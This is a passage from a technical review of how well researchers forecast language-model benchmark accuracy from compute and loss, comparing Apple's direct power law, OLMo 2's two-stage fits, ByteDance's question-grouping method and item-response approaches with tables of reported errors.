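| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

The Mamba models trained on the Pile and on C4 have almost the same validation loss, but the C4 model is better on HellaSwag and PIQA and worse on ARC-Easy and MMLU. Models of the two architectures trained on the same text differ by at most 0.04 on HellaSwag and PIQA.

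ARC-Easy is an exception to the conclusion that architecture hardly matters. Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same validation loss, but their ARC-Easy losses differ by 0.46, more than the 0.27 between the Mamba models trained on the Pile and on C4. A pair of slightly smaller FineWeb-Edu models differs by 0.36 in the same direction, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

These results are about task loss, and a stable task loss doesn't guarantee a useful accuracy curve. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve well.

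In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues looked at accuracy itself, training models with 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu and testing them on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models with the same validation loss had similar accuracy, even when the architecture was chosen at random. But the curves relating loss to accuracy differed greatly between benchmarks, and some were noisy or changed direction. The evidence is limited to small models and one training dataset, and models can easily have similar accuracy on a benchmark where nearly all of them are guessing.

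These findings are compatible with the change on CommonsenseQA, because both papers scored all their models with the same test software. The link between loss and accuracy is stable only if both the training text and the test stay the same.

### What a developer with one fixed recipe can conclude

A developer who keeps the training text and the tests fixed can use validation loss to compare architectures and training settings. If a change lowers the loss for the same compute, the model should reach any given level of accuracy with less compute, even if nobody can forecast how much it will need. It is still worth checking a few benchmarks directly, as ARC-Easy shows.

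The choice of validation text also matters less with a fixed recipe. When all the models are trained on the same text, their losses on C4 and on code should fall together along a single curve. Switching between C4 and code then stretches the loss axis in the same way for every model and can't change their order.

The developer can't conclude that the accuracy curve will be simple, or that it will continue the same way beyond the small models. A clean CommonsenseQA curve in someone else's study isn't enough to show this either, particularly if that study used different prompts or a different number of options. The developer has to plot the curve with the same test that will score the target model.

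Changes to the training text are a larger problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted the curves slightly. Many developers, including the OLMo 2 team, switch to specially selected text near the end of training, so a curve fitted before the switch may be wrong for the finished model.

Comparing benchmark scores at the same model size is a safer way to choose between training texts. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their 25 text collections using models with 150 million parameters, and the ranking correctly predicted the better collection at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of the 300 pairs. None of the eight curve-fitting methods they tried did better for the same compute.

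Even when the recipe was identical except for the seed, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models trained on some of the text collections varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. If a forecast for a model of this size misses by 1 or 2 points, the developer would need to repeat the training run with different seeds to know whether the forecast or the seed caused the error.

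## Twelve benchmarks forecast directly from compute at Apple

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple have produced the best forecasts of single benchmarks so far. Their forecasts directly from compute missed by an average of 2.0 points on twelve benchmarks. They kept the tests and the training recipe fixed across about 130 training experiments, with one architecture, one tokenizer and one set of rules for the learning rate and batch size. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% program code and 10% solved maths problems. The largest models had 17 billion parameters and trained on about 350 billion tokens. The paper appeared in December 2025, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2026.

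For the main forecasts, every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, compute determines both the model's size and the length of its training, so a formula can use compute as its only input without losing information about either.

### A power law for the logarithm of accuracy

The direct law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy and C the compute. A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right side shrinks towards zero and Q rises towards 100%. On ARC-Easy, α is about 0.18, so ten times the compute divides −ln Q by 1.5. On GSM8K, α is about 0.37 and the divisor is 2.4. (The published table of coefficients seems to print e^(−α) and ln A under the headings for A and α. Read that way, the curves roughly match the reported scores.)

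On multiple-choice benchmarks, Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is zero and a perfect score is 100%. For five of these benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. These models averaged 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, although random guessing would score about 25% on both, since most of their questions have four options. Very weak models evidently don't pick options evenly, perhaps because an option's length or wording still affects the probability they assign to it.

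A hypothetical four-option benchmark shows why the law gives an S-shaped curve. With α = 0.2, multiplying compute by 32 halves A/C^α, because 32^0.2 = 2.

| Compute relative to the first row | A/C^α | Q | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 26.4% | |
| 32 | 2 | 14% | 35.2% | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 37% | 52.6% | 17.4 |
| 32,768 | 0.5 | 61% | 70.5% | 17.9 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 78% | 83.4% | 12.9 |
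| 34 million | 0.125 | 88% | 91.2% | 7.8 |

With x = A/C^α, Q grows at a rate of α·x·e^(−x) per unit of ln C. Accuracy barely moves when compute is very low, because e^(−x) is almost zero, or when it is very high, because x is almost zero. Growth is fastest at x = 1, where Q is 37% and accuracy on a four-option test is 53%. Scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag speed up before they slow down, which a plain power law for accuracy can't match because its gains only ever slow down.

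The law is also easy to fit. Taking logarithms again gives

ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α ln C

which is a straight line with one best solution, whereas a search for the best sigmoid can end at a poor one. The price is that scores near chance become very influential. A fall in Q from 2% to 1% changes −ln Q from 3.9 to 4.6, and a score below chance has no logarithm at all. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance.

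### Errors on the twelve benchmarks

The models in the fit used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the target models used up to 6.7 times that maximum. The four benchmarks new to this section are SciQ, which contains science exam questions, WebQS and TriviaQA, which contain factual questions, and HumanEval, which contains short Python programming tasks. The table gives the average error over the target models. The scores are approximate because they were calculated by dividing the absolute errors by the relative ones.

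| Benchmark | Answer | Targets' average score | Direct law: absolute error | Direct law: relative error | Flexible curve: absolute error | Direct law with a ceiling: absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Chosen | 93% | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Chosen | 52% | 0.7 | 1.3% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Winogrande | Chosen | 73% | 1.2 | 1.6% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| PIQA | Chosen | 81% | 1.5 | 1.9% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
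| LBPP | Written | 11% | 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| WebQS | Written | 23% | 1.7 | 7.3% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HumanEval | Written | 33% | 1.7 | 5.1% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| ARC-Easy | Chosen | 79% | 1.9 | 2.4% | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| LAMBADA | Written | 75% | 2.6 | 3.5% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | Written | 42% | 2.6 | 6.2% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| HellaSwag | Chosen | 80% | 3.0 | 3.7% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | Written | 58% | 5.6 | 9.7% | 8.1 | 6.4 |
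| Average | | | 2.0 | 4.7% | 2.5 | 1.5 |

LBPP has the largest relative error because its scores are low. The fitted curve rises from about 7% at the largest model in the fit to 13% at the largest target, so an error of 1.5 points is about a quarter of that increase.

GSM8K has the largest absolute error in every column, but its fitted curve also rises the most, gaining about 24 points over the same range, compared with 4 on PIQA and 3 on SciQ. The error is about a quarter of the gain on GSM8K and more than a third on PIQA. The small error on SciQ is less impressive than it looks, because repeating the score of the largest model in the fit would have been nearly right.

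Tasks with written answers were harder to forecast than multiple-choice tasks, with an average error of 2.6 points against 1.5. They were more often predictable in the 46-task analysis, but that analysis counted a task as predictable if its existing results closely followed a curve. Forecast errors can still be larger when a smooth curve is climbing steeply.

The last two columns show how much depends on the formula. The flexible curve has six adjustable numbers and can change slope partway. It beats the direct law on six of the twelve benchmarks but misses ARC-Easy by three times as much. The version with a ceiling is

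−ln Q = A/C^α + E

where e^(−E) is the highest score that any amount of compute could reach. This allows for mislabelled and ambiguous questions. HellaSwag benefits, as one would expect on a test where the largest models are getting close to the top, and its error falls from 3.0 points to 0.8.

The ceiling doesn't explain all the improvement. On seven benchmarks, including LBPP and ARC-Easy, the fit left the ceiling at 100%, yet most of the errors still changed. Krajewski and colleagues also switched to a fitting method that gives less weight to outlying points for this version, and on LBPP this alone seems to have halved the error. On WebQS the fit put the ceiling at 51%, which they consider unlikely to be right, but a wrong ceiling has little effect while the models are far below it, and the forecast missed by only 0.3 points.

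Forecasting the average score was more accurate than most of the forecasts for single benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues averaged the rescaled scores on ten of the benchmarks, leaving out GSM8K and LBPP, and fitted the direct law to the result. Its forecasts for the larger models were off by 1.2 points. The single forecasts for these ten were off by about 2.2 points on the same rescaled scores, so averaging removed roughly half the error.

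Apple's researchers also forecast HumanEval scores when a model may make several attempts and passes if any of them works. Their formula adds the number of attempts as a second input. For larger models or more than 32 attempts, its forecasts were off by an average of 2.8 points.

### Direct and two-stage forecasts from the same models

Krajewski and colleagues also built two versions of a two-stage forecast from their own models, which allows a fairer comparison than setting their errors beside another study's. Both versions predict the loss on the correct answers from compute, then predict accuracy from that loss, one with a straight line and the other with a sigmoid.

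| Method | Average absolute error on larger models | Standard deviation between benchmarks | Typical error on the data used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Flexible direct curve | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The direct law's average error is 1.5 points here but 2.0 in the benchmark table. The paper describes both as averages over all the benchmarks, but the lower figure apparently covers only ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. Averaging those five rows reproduces the 1.5 points, the standard deviation and the average relative error of 1.96%, as well as the results for the flexible curve.

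Restricting the comparison to these five would make sense, because all of them use ranked classification, where the loss on the correct option is easy to measure. As Krajewski and colleagues point out, it isn't obvious which loss to use for a program or a written solution. But the restriction leaves out GSM8K and the coding tests. The direct law can forecast those without a choice of loss, which is a practical advantage whether or not it is more accurate.

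Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors, with the second stage amplifying mistakes from the first. This happened on both ARC benchmarks in the OLMo 2 forecasts. But errors from the two stages can also cancel, and the paper doesn't report the stages separately, so the explanation remains untested on its data.

Having two stages can't be the whole problem, because some two-stage forecasts are identical to the direct law. Suppose the loss falls towards its floor E as L − E = B/C^α, and accuracy depends on the loss as Q = e^(−c(L − E)). Substituting the first formula into the second gives −ln Q = cB/C^α, which is the direct law with A = cB. The methods differ in the shape of the curve and in how many numbers they fit to the data. The sigmoid second stage alone has four adjustable numbers, while the whole direct law has two. The straight-line second stage also has two,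 but it can't level off as accuracy approaches 100%.

The choice of loss may matter too. Krajewski and colleagues tested several losses, found that nearly all track accuracy closely, with an R² above 0.95, and concluded that the choice is unlikely to limit a forecast. But R² measures fit, and in the OLMo 2 study, two losses whose curves both looked reasonable on the small models gave errors of 10.4 and 0.9 points on ARC-Challenge. The Apple comparison tests only one loss on the larger models, so another might have narrowed the gap.

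Other results don't show a general advantage for direct forecasts. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, the target model used 8 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, a slightly longer extrapolation than Apple's. Its loss on the correct answers and its average CORE score both landed on their predicted curves. When Patel and colleagues extrapolated within one training run, a sigmoid that predicted directly from training steps did about as well as a curve based on validation loss. The Apple results are good evidence for one simple direct law but weaker evidence against two-stage forecasts in general.

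### Why one step worked less well for OLMo 2

Bhagia and colleagues concluded that their own one-step forecast was less robust than two stages. Written out, their merged formula is

Acc(N, D) = a/(1 + exp(−(A/N^α + B/D^β + E))) + b

For the 7B model, the direct forecast had larger errors than the two-stage forecast on four of the eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa.

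The paper also puts the formula's average error above 30 points, which is inconsistent with its task-by-task results. Even if the CommonsenseQA and Social IQa forecasts for the 7B model had been as wrong as possible, the average error over eight benchmarks would be only about 20 points.

The two direct forecasts have little in common apart from skipping the loss:

| | One-step fit for OLMo 2 | Direct law at Apple |
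|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Parameters and tokens | Compute |
| Numbers to fit | 7 | 2 |
| Models available for the fit | 16 | About 40 |
| Floor and ceiling of accuracy | Fitted | Set beforehand |
| Tokens per parameter in the fit | 20 to 200 | About 20 |
| Tokens per parameter in the targets | About 570 and 380 | About 20 |

Sixteen scores give little more than two data points for each fitted number, while the Apple models give up to twenty. In a two-stage forecast, the measured losses determine the expression A/N^α + B/D^β + E. In the merged formula, that expression is an unobserved number inside the sigmoid, so a change in it can offset a change in a or b. Many combinations of fitted numbers then match the small models about equally well but give different predictions for the target. Bhagia and colleagues also note that the merged formula is harder to fit because it isn't convex, so a search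 can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

Krajewski and colleagues have a closer counterpart to the merged formula, for models with different numbers of tokens per parameter:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The direct formula has four numbers to fit, because chance accuracy and the 100% ceiling replace a, b and E. Apple's researchers fitted it to models with roughly 10 to 80 tokens per parameter and tested it on runs with more than 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs or with 160 tokens per parameter. The average error was 0.9 points on the fitted models and 1.8 points (a 6.4% relative error) on the test runs.

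A one-step forecast from parameters and tokens can therefore work when there are enough models and few numbers to fit. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the formula, because the OLMo 2 targets were also much further from the small models. Fitting Apple's four-number formula to the sixteen OLMo 2 models would help to separate the effect of the formula from the effect of that distance.

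### How demanding the test was

The Apple forecasts extrapolate only a short way. The models in the fit span a 2,000-fold range of compute, and the targets use at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of them. On the curves' logarithmic scale, the 7B OLMo 2 target was more than twice as far from its small models. The shorter extrapolation partly explains why the ARC-Challenge error was 0.7 points, compared with more than 10 for OLMo 2.

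Most of the targets were even closer to the largest model in the fit. The list of experiments has ten runs with about 20 tokens per parameter and more than 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Four used at most about twice the compute of the largest model in the fit, and only three were at the full distance. The average errors include both near and far targets, so the error for the largest models alone may be higher.

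Krajewski and colleagues varied the boundary between the models used for fitting and those used for testing. They counted a forecast as successful if its relative error was below 10%, and the direct law did so with less compute than either two-stage version. Every method needed a minimum amount of compute, which differed by benchmark, and they warn that fits made with less than that can be brittle.

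Dropping models near chance has a similar effect. The rule is fair because a forecaster can apply it before training the target model, but it limits the claim to benchmarks that small models have already begun to learn. The law can't show when accuracy will begin to rise, because the filter removes the models that might show early signs of it. For LBPP, where scores were low throughout, Krajewski and colleagues relaxed the filter to 2 points so that enough models would remain.

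Fixing the number of tokens per parameter also makes forecasting easier. *Skaling* (2026) forecast loss with a separate power law for each ratio, and the average error was 0.77% near the most efficient ratio. The error was 3.47% with the standard formula, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens and was used for the OLMo 2 forecasts. These results are for loss rather than accuracy, but they suggest that part of Apple's success comes from studying one ratio at a time. However, a developer can't use such a law to predict the effect of training a smaller model for longer.

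The training text matters even more. Krajewski and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained only on C4, using 44 compute budgets up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. These models scored more than 10 points above chance on eight benchmarks, where the direct law fitted about as well as before, but stayed at chance on code and maths. Whether GSM8K and HumanEval scores rise at a given level of compute therefore depends on the training mixture. The C4 experiment tested only the law's fit, because none of its models was large enough to serve as a target for forecasts.

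The twelve benchmarks don't include MMLU, BoolQ, Social IQa, CommonsenseQA or OpenBookQA. The last four were noisy, inconsistent between studies or too short to measure precisely, so the Apple average may partly reflect an easier selection. But the twelve do include Winogrande, which Bhagia and colleagues had set aside as too noisy, and the direct law missed it by only 1.2 points.

Newer work has forecast loss across a larger gap in compute, but not yet accuracy. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, forecast the final loss of a Microsoft model to within 0.3% at about 130 times the compute of the smaller models. It also fitted a power law to HellaSwag accuracy, after a transformation that likewise produces an S-shaped curve, but it reports errors for larger models only for loss.

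## Predictable and unpredictable questions inside one benchmark

Apple's direct law and the two-stage forecasts all fit one curve to a whole benchmark. But accuracy on a benchmark is an average over its questions:

Acc(C) = [p₁(C) + p₂(C) + … + p_N(C)]/N

As training compute increases, a model's chance of answering correctly rises at different rates for different questions, and for some it falls before it rises. The total score can therefore be flat or bent even when every question follows a simple curve.

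### How different questions add up

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 100 four-option questions, some of them misleading. On the misleading questions, a little knowledge makes a wrong answer more attractive, so as models get larger, their accuracy at first falls below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Compute relative to the first row | 40 easy questions | 20 hard questions | 40 misleading questions | Whole benchmark |
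|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 15% | 27% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 50% | 55% | 64% |

In the first three rows, the decline on the misleading questions exactly cancels the gains on the easy ones. A forecaster with only those rows would probably predict about 27% for the largest model, which scores 64%.

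Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on MMLU. They sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty and compared 56 models. As scale increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends roughly offset each other until about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, where the overall score began to climb.

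One of the hardest questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. Models below that level of compute gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. Overlooking that word can't be the whole explanation, because "cold to hot ever" also got 29%.

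The sorting may exaggerate the pattern, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same small models. If those models share a wrong guess by chance, the question goes into the hardest group, and larger models would probably do better on it anyway. Wu and Lo also fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of MMLU and averaged them. The average predicted the sharp rise, which a sigmoid fitted to the total score missed. But they found where the rise starts by looking at the larger models' scores, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

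Differences in difficulty between questions can distort the curve from loss to accuracy, even when no question is misleading. If L is a model's loss on the whole right answer, in natural logarithms, the model gives that answer a probability of e^(−L). Losses of 0.1 and 3 on two questions correspond to probabilities of 90% and 5%, which average 48%, but the average loss of 1.55 corresponds to only 21%. With losses of 1.5 and 1.6, both calculations give 21%. When the losses differ only slightly, the average probability exceeds the probability at the average loss by about e^(−μ)·σ²/2, where μ is the mean loss and σ² its variance. A formula based on the average loss therefore works best for questions of similar difficulty.

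### Forecasting groups of similar questions

This is the reasoning behind the method of Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, who work at ByteDance. (Their theorem gives the gap as σ²/(2μ), apparently because they put losses into a formula derived for probabilities, but that expression also shrinks as the losses become more alike.) They trained eight small models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and forecast a target with 70 billion. The target trained on 8 trillion tokens, with about 27 times the compute of the largest small model. The method has five steps:

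1. Each small model answers every question 100 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The share of right answers is its pass rate on that question.
2. A clustering algorithm groups questions whose pass rates change with scale in a similar way. Each group needs at least ten questions. Questions that fit no group drop out, and so do those that every small model failed all 100 times.
3. The researchers fit a curve to each group, Acc(C) = g + (1 − g)·exp(−a/C^b − c). Here g is the guessing level and c sets a ceiling. Apple's direct law with a ceiling has the same form.
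4. They drop any group whose curve barely rises or has too low a ceiling. The weighted average of the other groups' forecasts is the forecast for the "predictable subset".
5. A second curve converts accuracy on this subset into accuracy on the full benchmark. The researchers fit it to the small models and one outside model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, and make it pass through 0% and 100% at the ends.

Among the eight benchmarks, MATH contains competition maths problems, BBH contains hard tasks from BIG-bench, and MBPP tests writing short Python programs. AGIEval uses questions from human exams, DROP has reading questions that often need counting or arithmetic, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions in the style of MMLU. The table gives absolute errors in percentage points. The two-stage forecast uses general loss rather than task loss, and the direct curve is an exponential fitted to the whole benchmark.

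| Benchmark | Target's score | Two-stage forecast | Direct curve | Grouping, without Qwen2-72B | Grouping, with Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.6% | 9.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| MATH | 48.0% | 7.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| BBH | 81.7% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 80.7% | 5.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| MBPP | 68.0% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| AGIEval | 58.2% | 1.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
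| DROP | 76.8% | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.3% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Two other baselines did about as badly as the two-stage forecast. A flexible curve with several segments had an average error of 5.2 points and missed BBH by 13.1, and a curve fitted to pass rates instead of accuracy had an average error of 5.0. The main advantage of the full grouping method is that it had no large errors, although the direct curve was closer on TriviaQA and MBPP.

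The idea of fitting curves to parts of a benchmark is older. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) compared a curve for each question with a single curve for the whole test. On HumanEval, a model with 2.4 billion parameters had a pass rate of 5.99%. The separate curves predicted 5.99%, and the single curve predicted 6.55%. But the single curve was closer on a task about identifying films from emoji. Some questions didn't follow the fitted law at all, which is one reason to fit groups of questions instead.

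Xu and colleagues exclude ranked classification because accuracy in that format also depends on the wrong options, which their formula doesn't cover. Their results therefore don't show whether grouping would have fixed the ARC forecasts for OLMo 2.

### The questions that drop out

The share of questions outside the predictable subset varies enormously. Xu and colleagues give it for three benchmarks:

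| Benchmark | Questions in no group | Questions in dropped groups | Questions in the predictable subset | Error on the subset | Error on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 33.6% | 13.0% | 53.4% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MATH | 6.3% | 16.9% | 76.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.4% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

For the other five benchmarks, they report only the share of questions that fit no group. The full share outside the subset is therefore at least 7% on GSM8K, about 12% on TriviaQA and AGIEval, 20% on DROP and 22% on MBPP.

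On BBH, many of the questions left out of the predictable subset have pass rates that go up and down as compute increases. The method can't forecast these questions, yet BBH has the smallest error of the eight benchmarks. On GSM8K, the forecast for the subset was off by only 0.3 points, but converting it to a full score raised the error to 2.7. The size of the predictable subset therefore doesn't by itself determine how accurate the forecast is.

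Dropping groups helps on average. When Xu and colleagues removed the rules for discarding them, the average error rose from 1.6 points to 2.6, and the error on BBH rose to 5.3. The errors on MATH, MBPP and MMLU-Pro fell slightly, so some discarded groups evidently contained useful information.

The choice of clustering algorithm also affects the error. Four alternatives had average errors between 2.5 and 3.4 points. The comparison used the same 70-billion-parameter target as the main result, so the chosen algorithm may have done best partly by chance, and the error on a new model could be higher. The appendix describes nine pass rates per question, although there are only eight small models. Xu and colleagues state that they kept the target's results out of the grouping, but they don't explain the ninth rate.

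### Why the conversion needs a strong model

In the invented benchmark, a forecaster might keep only the easy questions, since accuracy on those improves steadily. Small models that score 30%, 40% and 50% on them all score 27% overall. These points don't show what the overall score will be when accuracy on the easy questions reaches 80%. A straight line from the last small model to a perfect score on both the easy questions and the full benchmark would give 71%, which is 7 points too high. One outside model with 80% on the easy questions and 64% overall would correct the estimate, provided the same questions are difficult for it.

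The real forecasts use Qwen2-72B in this role. Adding it cut the error from 4.0 points to 0.8 on MATH and from 5.0 to 1.6 on AGIEval. It made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, where the subset is nearly the whole benchmark. A simpler version, which grouped the questions but forecast every group and skipped the conversion, had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.7 for the full method without Qwen2-72B. However, the two versions also used different clustering algorithms. Dropping questions and converting back seem to help mainly when a strong outside model is available.

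Qwen2-72B was also very close to the target in strength. Using its eight scores as the forecast would have given an average error of 2.6 points, better than all four baselines and about equal to the grouping method without Qwen2-72B. The grouping still helped, because two of the baselines remained much less accurate even when they included Qwen2-72B. The direct curve's average error stayed at 3.1 points and the flexible curve's fell from 5.2 to 3.6, compared with 1.6 for the grouping method.

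*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this kind of conversion more broadly. Across 19 benchmarks, it compared 11 ways to estimate a model's full score from at most 50 questions. When the new models resembled those used for fitting, a simple regression had an error 37% lower than the plain average over a random sample. When the new models were stronger, most methods did no better than the plain average. The ByteDance subsets contain far more than 50 questions, so converting their scores to full scores requires less extrapolation. But a developer forecasting a model stronger than any existing one would have no equivalent of Qwen2-72B.

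### A difficulty for each question and an ability for each model

Another approach keeps all the questions and estimates how hard each one is. It uses item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. The chance of a right answer is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and d sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. With d = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

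Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, estimate z and d for every question from existing models. They then fit a straight line from compute to ability for the new models:

θ = a·log C + b

The forecast score is the average of p over all the questions. Ability replaces the loss as the link between compute and score. The usual two-stage fit from compute has seven adjustable numbers per benchmark, while this one has two, because the question difficulties already determine the shape of the score curve. If the difficulties are widely spread, the score rises slowly. If they form two clusters, the score can rise in two steps, which a single sigmoid can't match. But as long as d is positive, each question's curve can only rise with ability, so the formula can't describe a misleading question.

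Each model family also needs its own fitted line from compute to ability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that base models with more compute sometimes score lower than base models from other families with less.

Truong and colleagues tested the method on the DataDecide models, which cover 25 training texts. They estimated the difficulties from models trained on five of the texts and used the other 20 for testing. For each new model, they measured ability with just 50 questions per benchmark, chosen to suit the model's level. That is 500 of the 37,682 questions, a saving of 98.7%. (The published figure of 99.9% compares the 50 questions for one benchmark with the total for all ten.)

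The measure of success was how often forecasts from smaller models were right about which of two training texts was better at 1 billion parameters. The comparison below is with a two-stage fit, and both methods predict the probability of the right option instead of accuracy.

| Result of the item response method | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| About as good as the two-stage fit | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU |
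| Better | CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, Social IQa |
| No usable trend | BoolQ, HellaSwag, Winogrande |

These gains in ranking don't measure the error in a forecast score. A method could rank every pair of training texts correctly and still forecast scores 10 points too high for all of them.

The failure on HellaSwag is surprising, since other methods forecast it well. Truong and colleagues attribute it to the questions being too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty is 0.29 on HellaSwag and 0.19 on BoolQ, against 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. If all the questions are about equally hard, choosing 50 to suit the model helps little. But similar questions should make a single curve fit better, so HellaSwag may still suit the other methods.

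### Difficulties in models trained on other data

The DataDecide test shows that estimates of question difficulty can carry over to models trained on new texts. The test is mild because all the models come from one project, and those used to estimate the difficulties apparently included some at the target size of 1 billion parameters. A developer forecasting the accuracy of a much larger model would have to estimate the difficulties from weaker models.

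In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models. They estimated question difficulties from 102 public models and applied them to checkpoints from six others, including one with 65 billion parameters. They then used the ability measured on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that tests a similar skill. With 50 questions, the average error was 8.8 places, compared with 15.2 for an earlier method of choosing questions. The difficulty estimates therefore hold up well enough to compare models from different developers, though they didn't forecast any scores from compute.

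The ByteDance groups carried over less well. Xu and colleagues reused them for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (here 32 billion) for each token. The average error on seven benchmarks was 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the direct curve, but the error was 5.3 points on BBH and 8.1 on MBPP. They also reused the groups after training the 70-billion-parameter model further on selected high-quality text. The average error was 2.2 points, with the largest errors on TriviaQA (4.8) and MATH (3.7).

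BBH provides the clearest evidence that one difficulty per question isn't enough. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 of its questions. Two of the models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, differed by only 14 right answers in total, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. A single difficulty per question could also produce many disagreements between two equally able models, if each had a middling chance on every question, but these disagreements varied with the type of question. Phi scored 92% on questions about adjective order and DeepSeek 56%, while on geometric shapes Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56%.

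Web of Lies, a BBH task with yes-or-no questions about who is telling the truth, is an even starker case. One model got every question right when the correct answer was "yes" (122 questions) and every question wrong when it was "no" (128 questions). Another did the reverse. For these models, a question's difficulty depends almost entirely on which answer is correct.

A preference for "yes" or "no" that changes between model sizes could also cause the irregular pass rates that Xu and colleagues found on BBH. They could check this by comparing the answers to the questions that dropped out. If the preference is the cause, averaging the pass rates separately for "yes" and "no" questions, then weighting the two averages equally, should remove much of the fluctuation. Grouping by pass rate alone would put the two kinds of question in different groups or discard them.

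## Maths and reasoning tests on which small models score near zero

The ByteDance grouping method leaves out questions that every small model fails in all 100 attempts. On a hard enough maths test, this excludes nearly every question. The small models' scores then form a flat line just above zero, which very different curves can fit.

In the three invented curves below, each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.5 for the slow curve, 2.5 for the medium one and 4 for the fast one.

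| Compute (FLOPs) | Slow curve | Medium curve | Fast curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10²¹ | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10²² | 2% | 6% | 22% |
| 10²³ | 9% | 43% | 94% |

A forecaster whose small models stop at 10²¹ FLOPs has to tell the curves apart at 10²⁰, where they differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, or about a quarter of a question on a 256-question test. More attempts at each question would reduce the noise, but answers that are right by accident can still hide a difference this small.

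### Delphi: an accurate loss forecast and a flat benchmark

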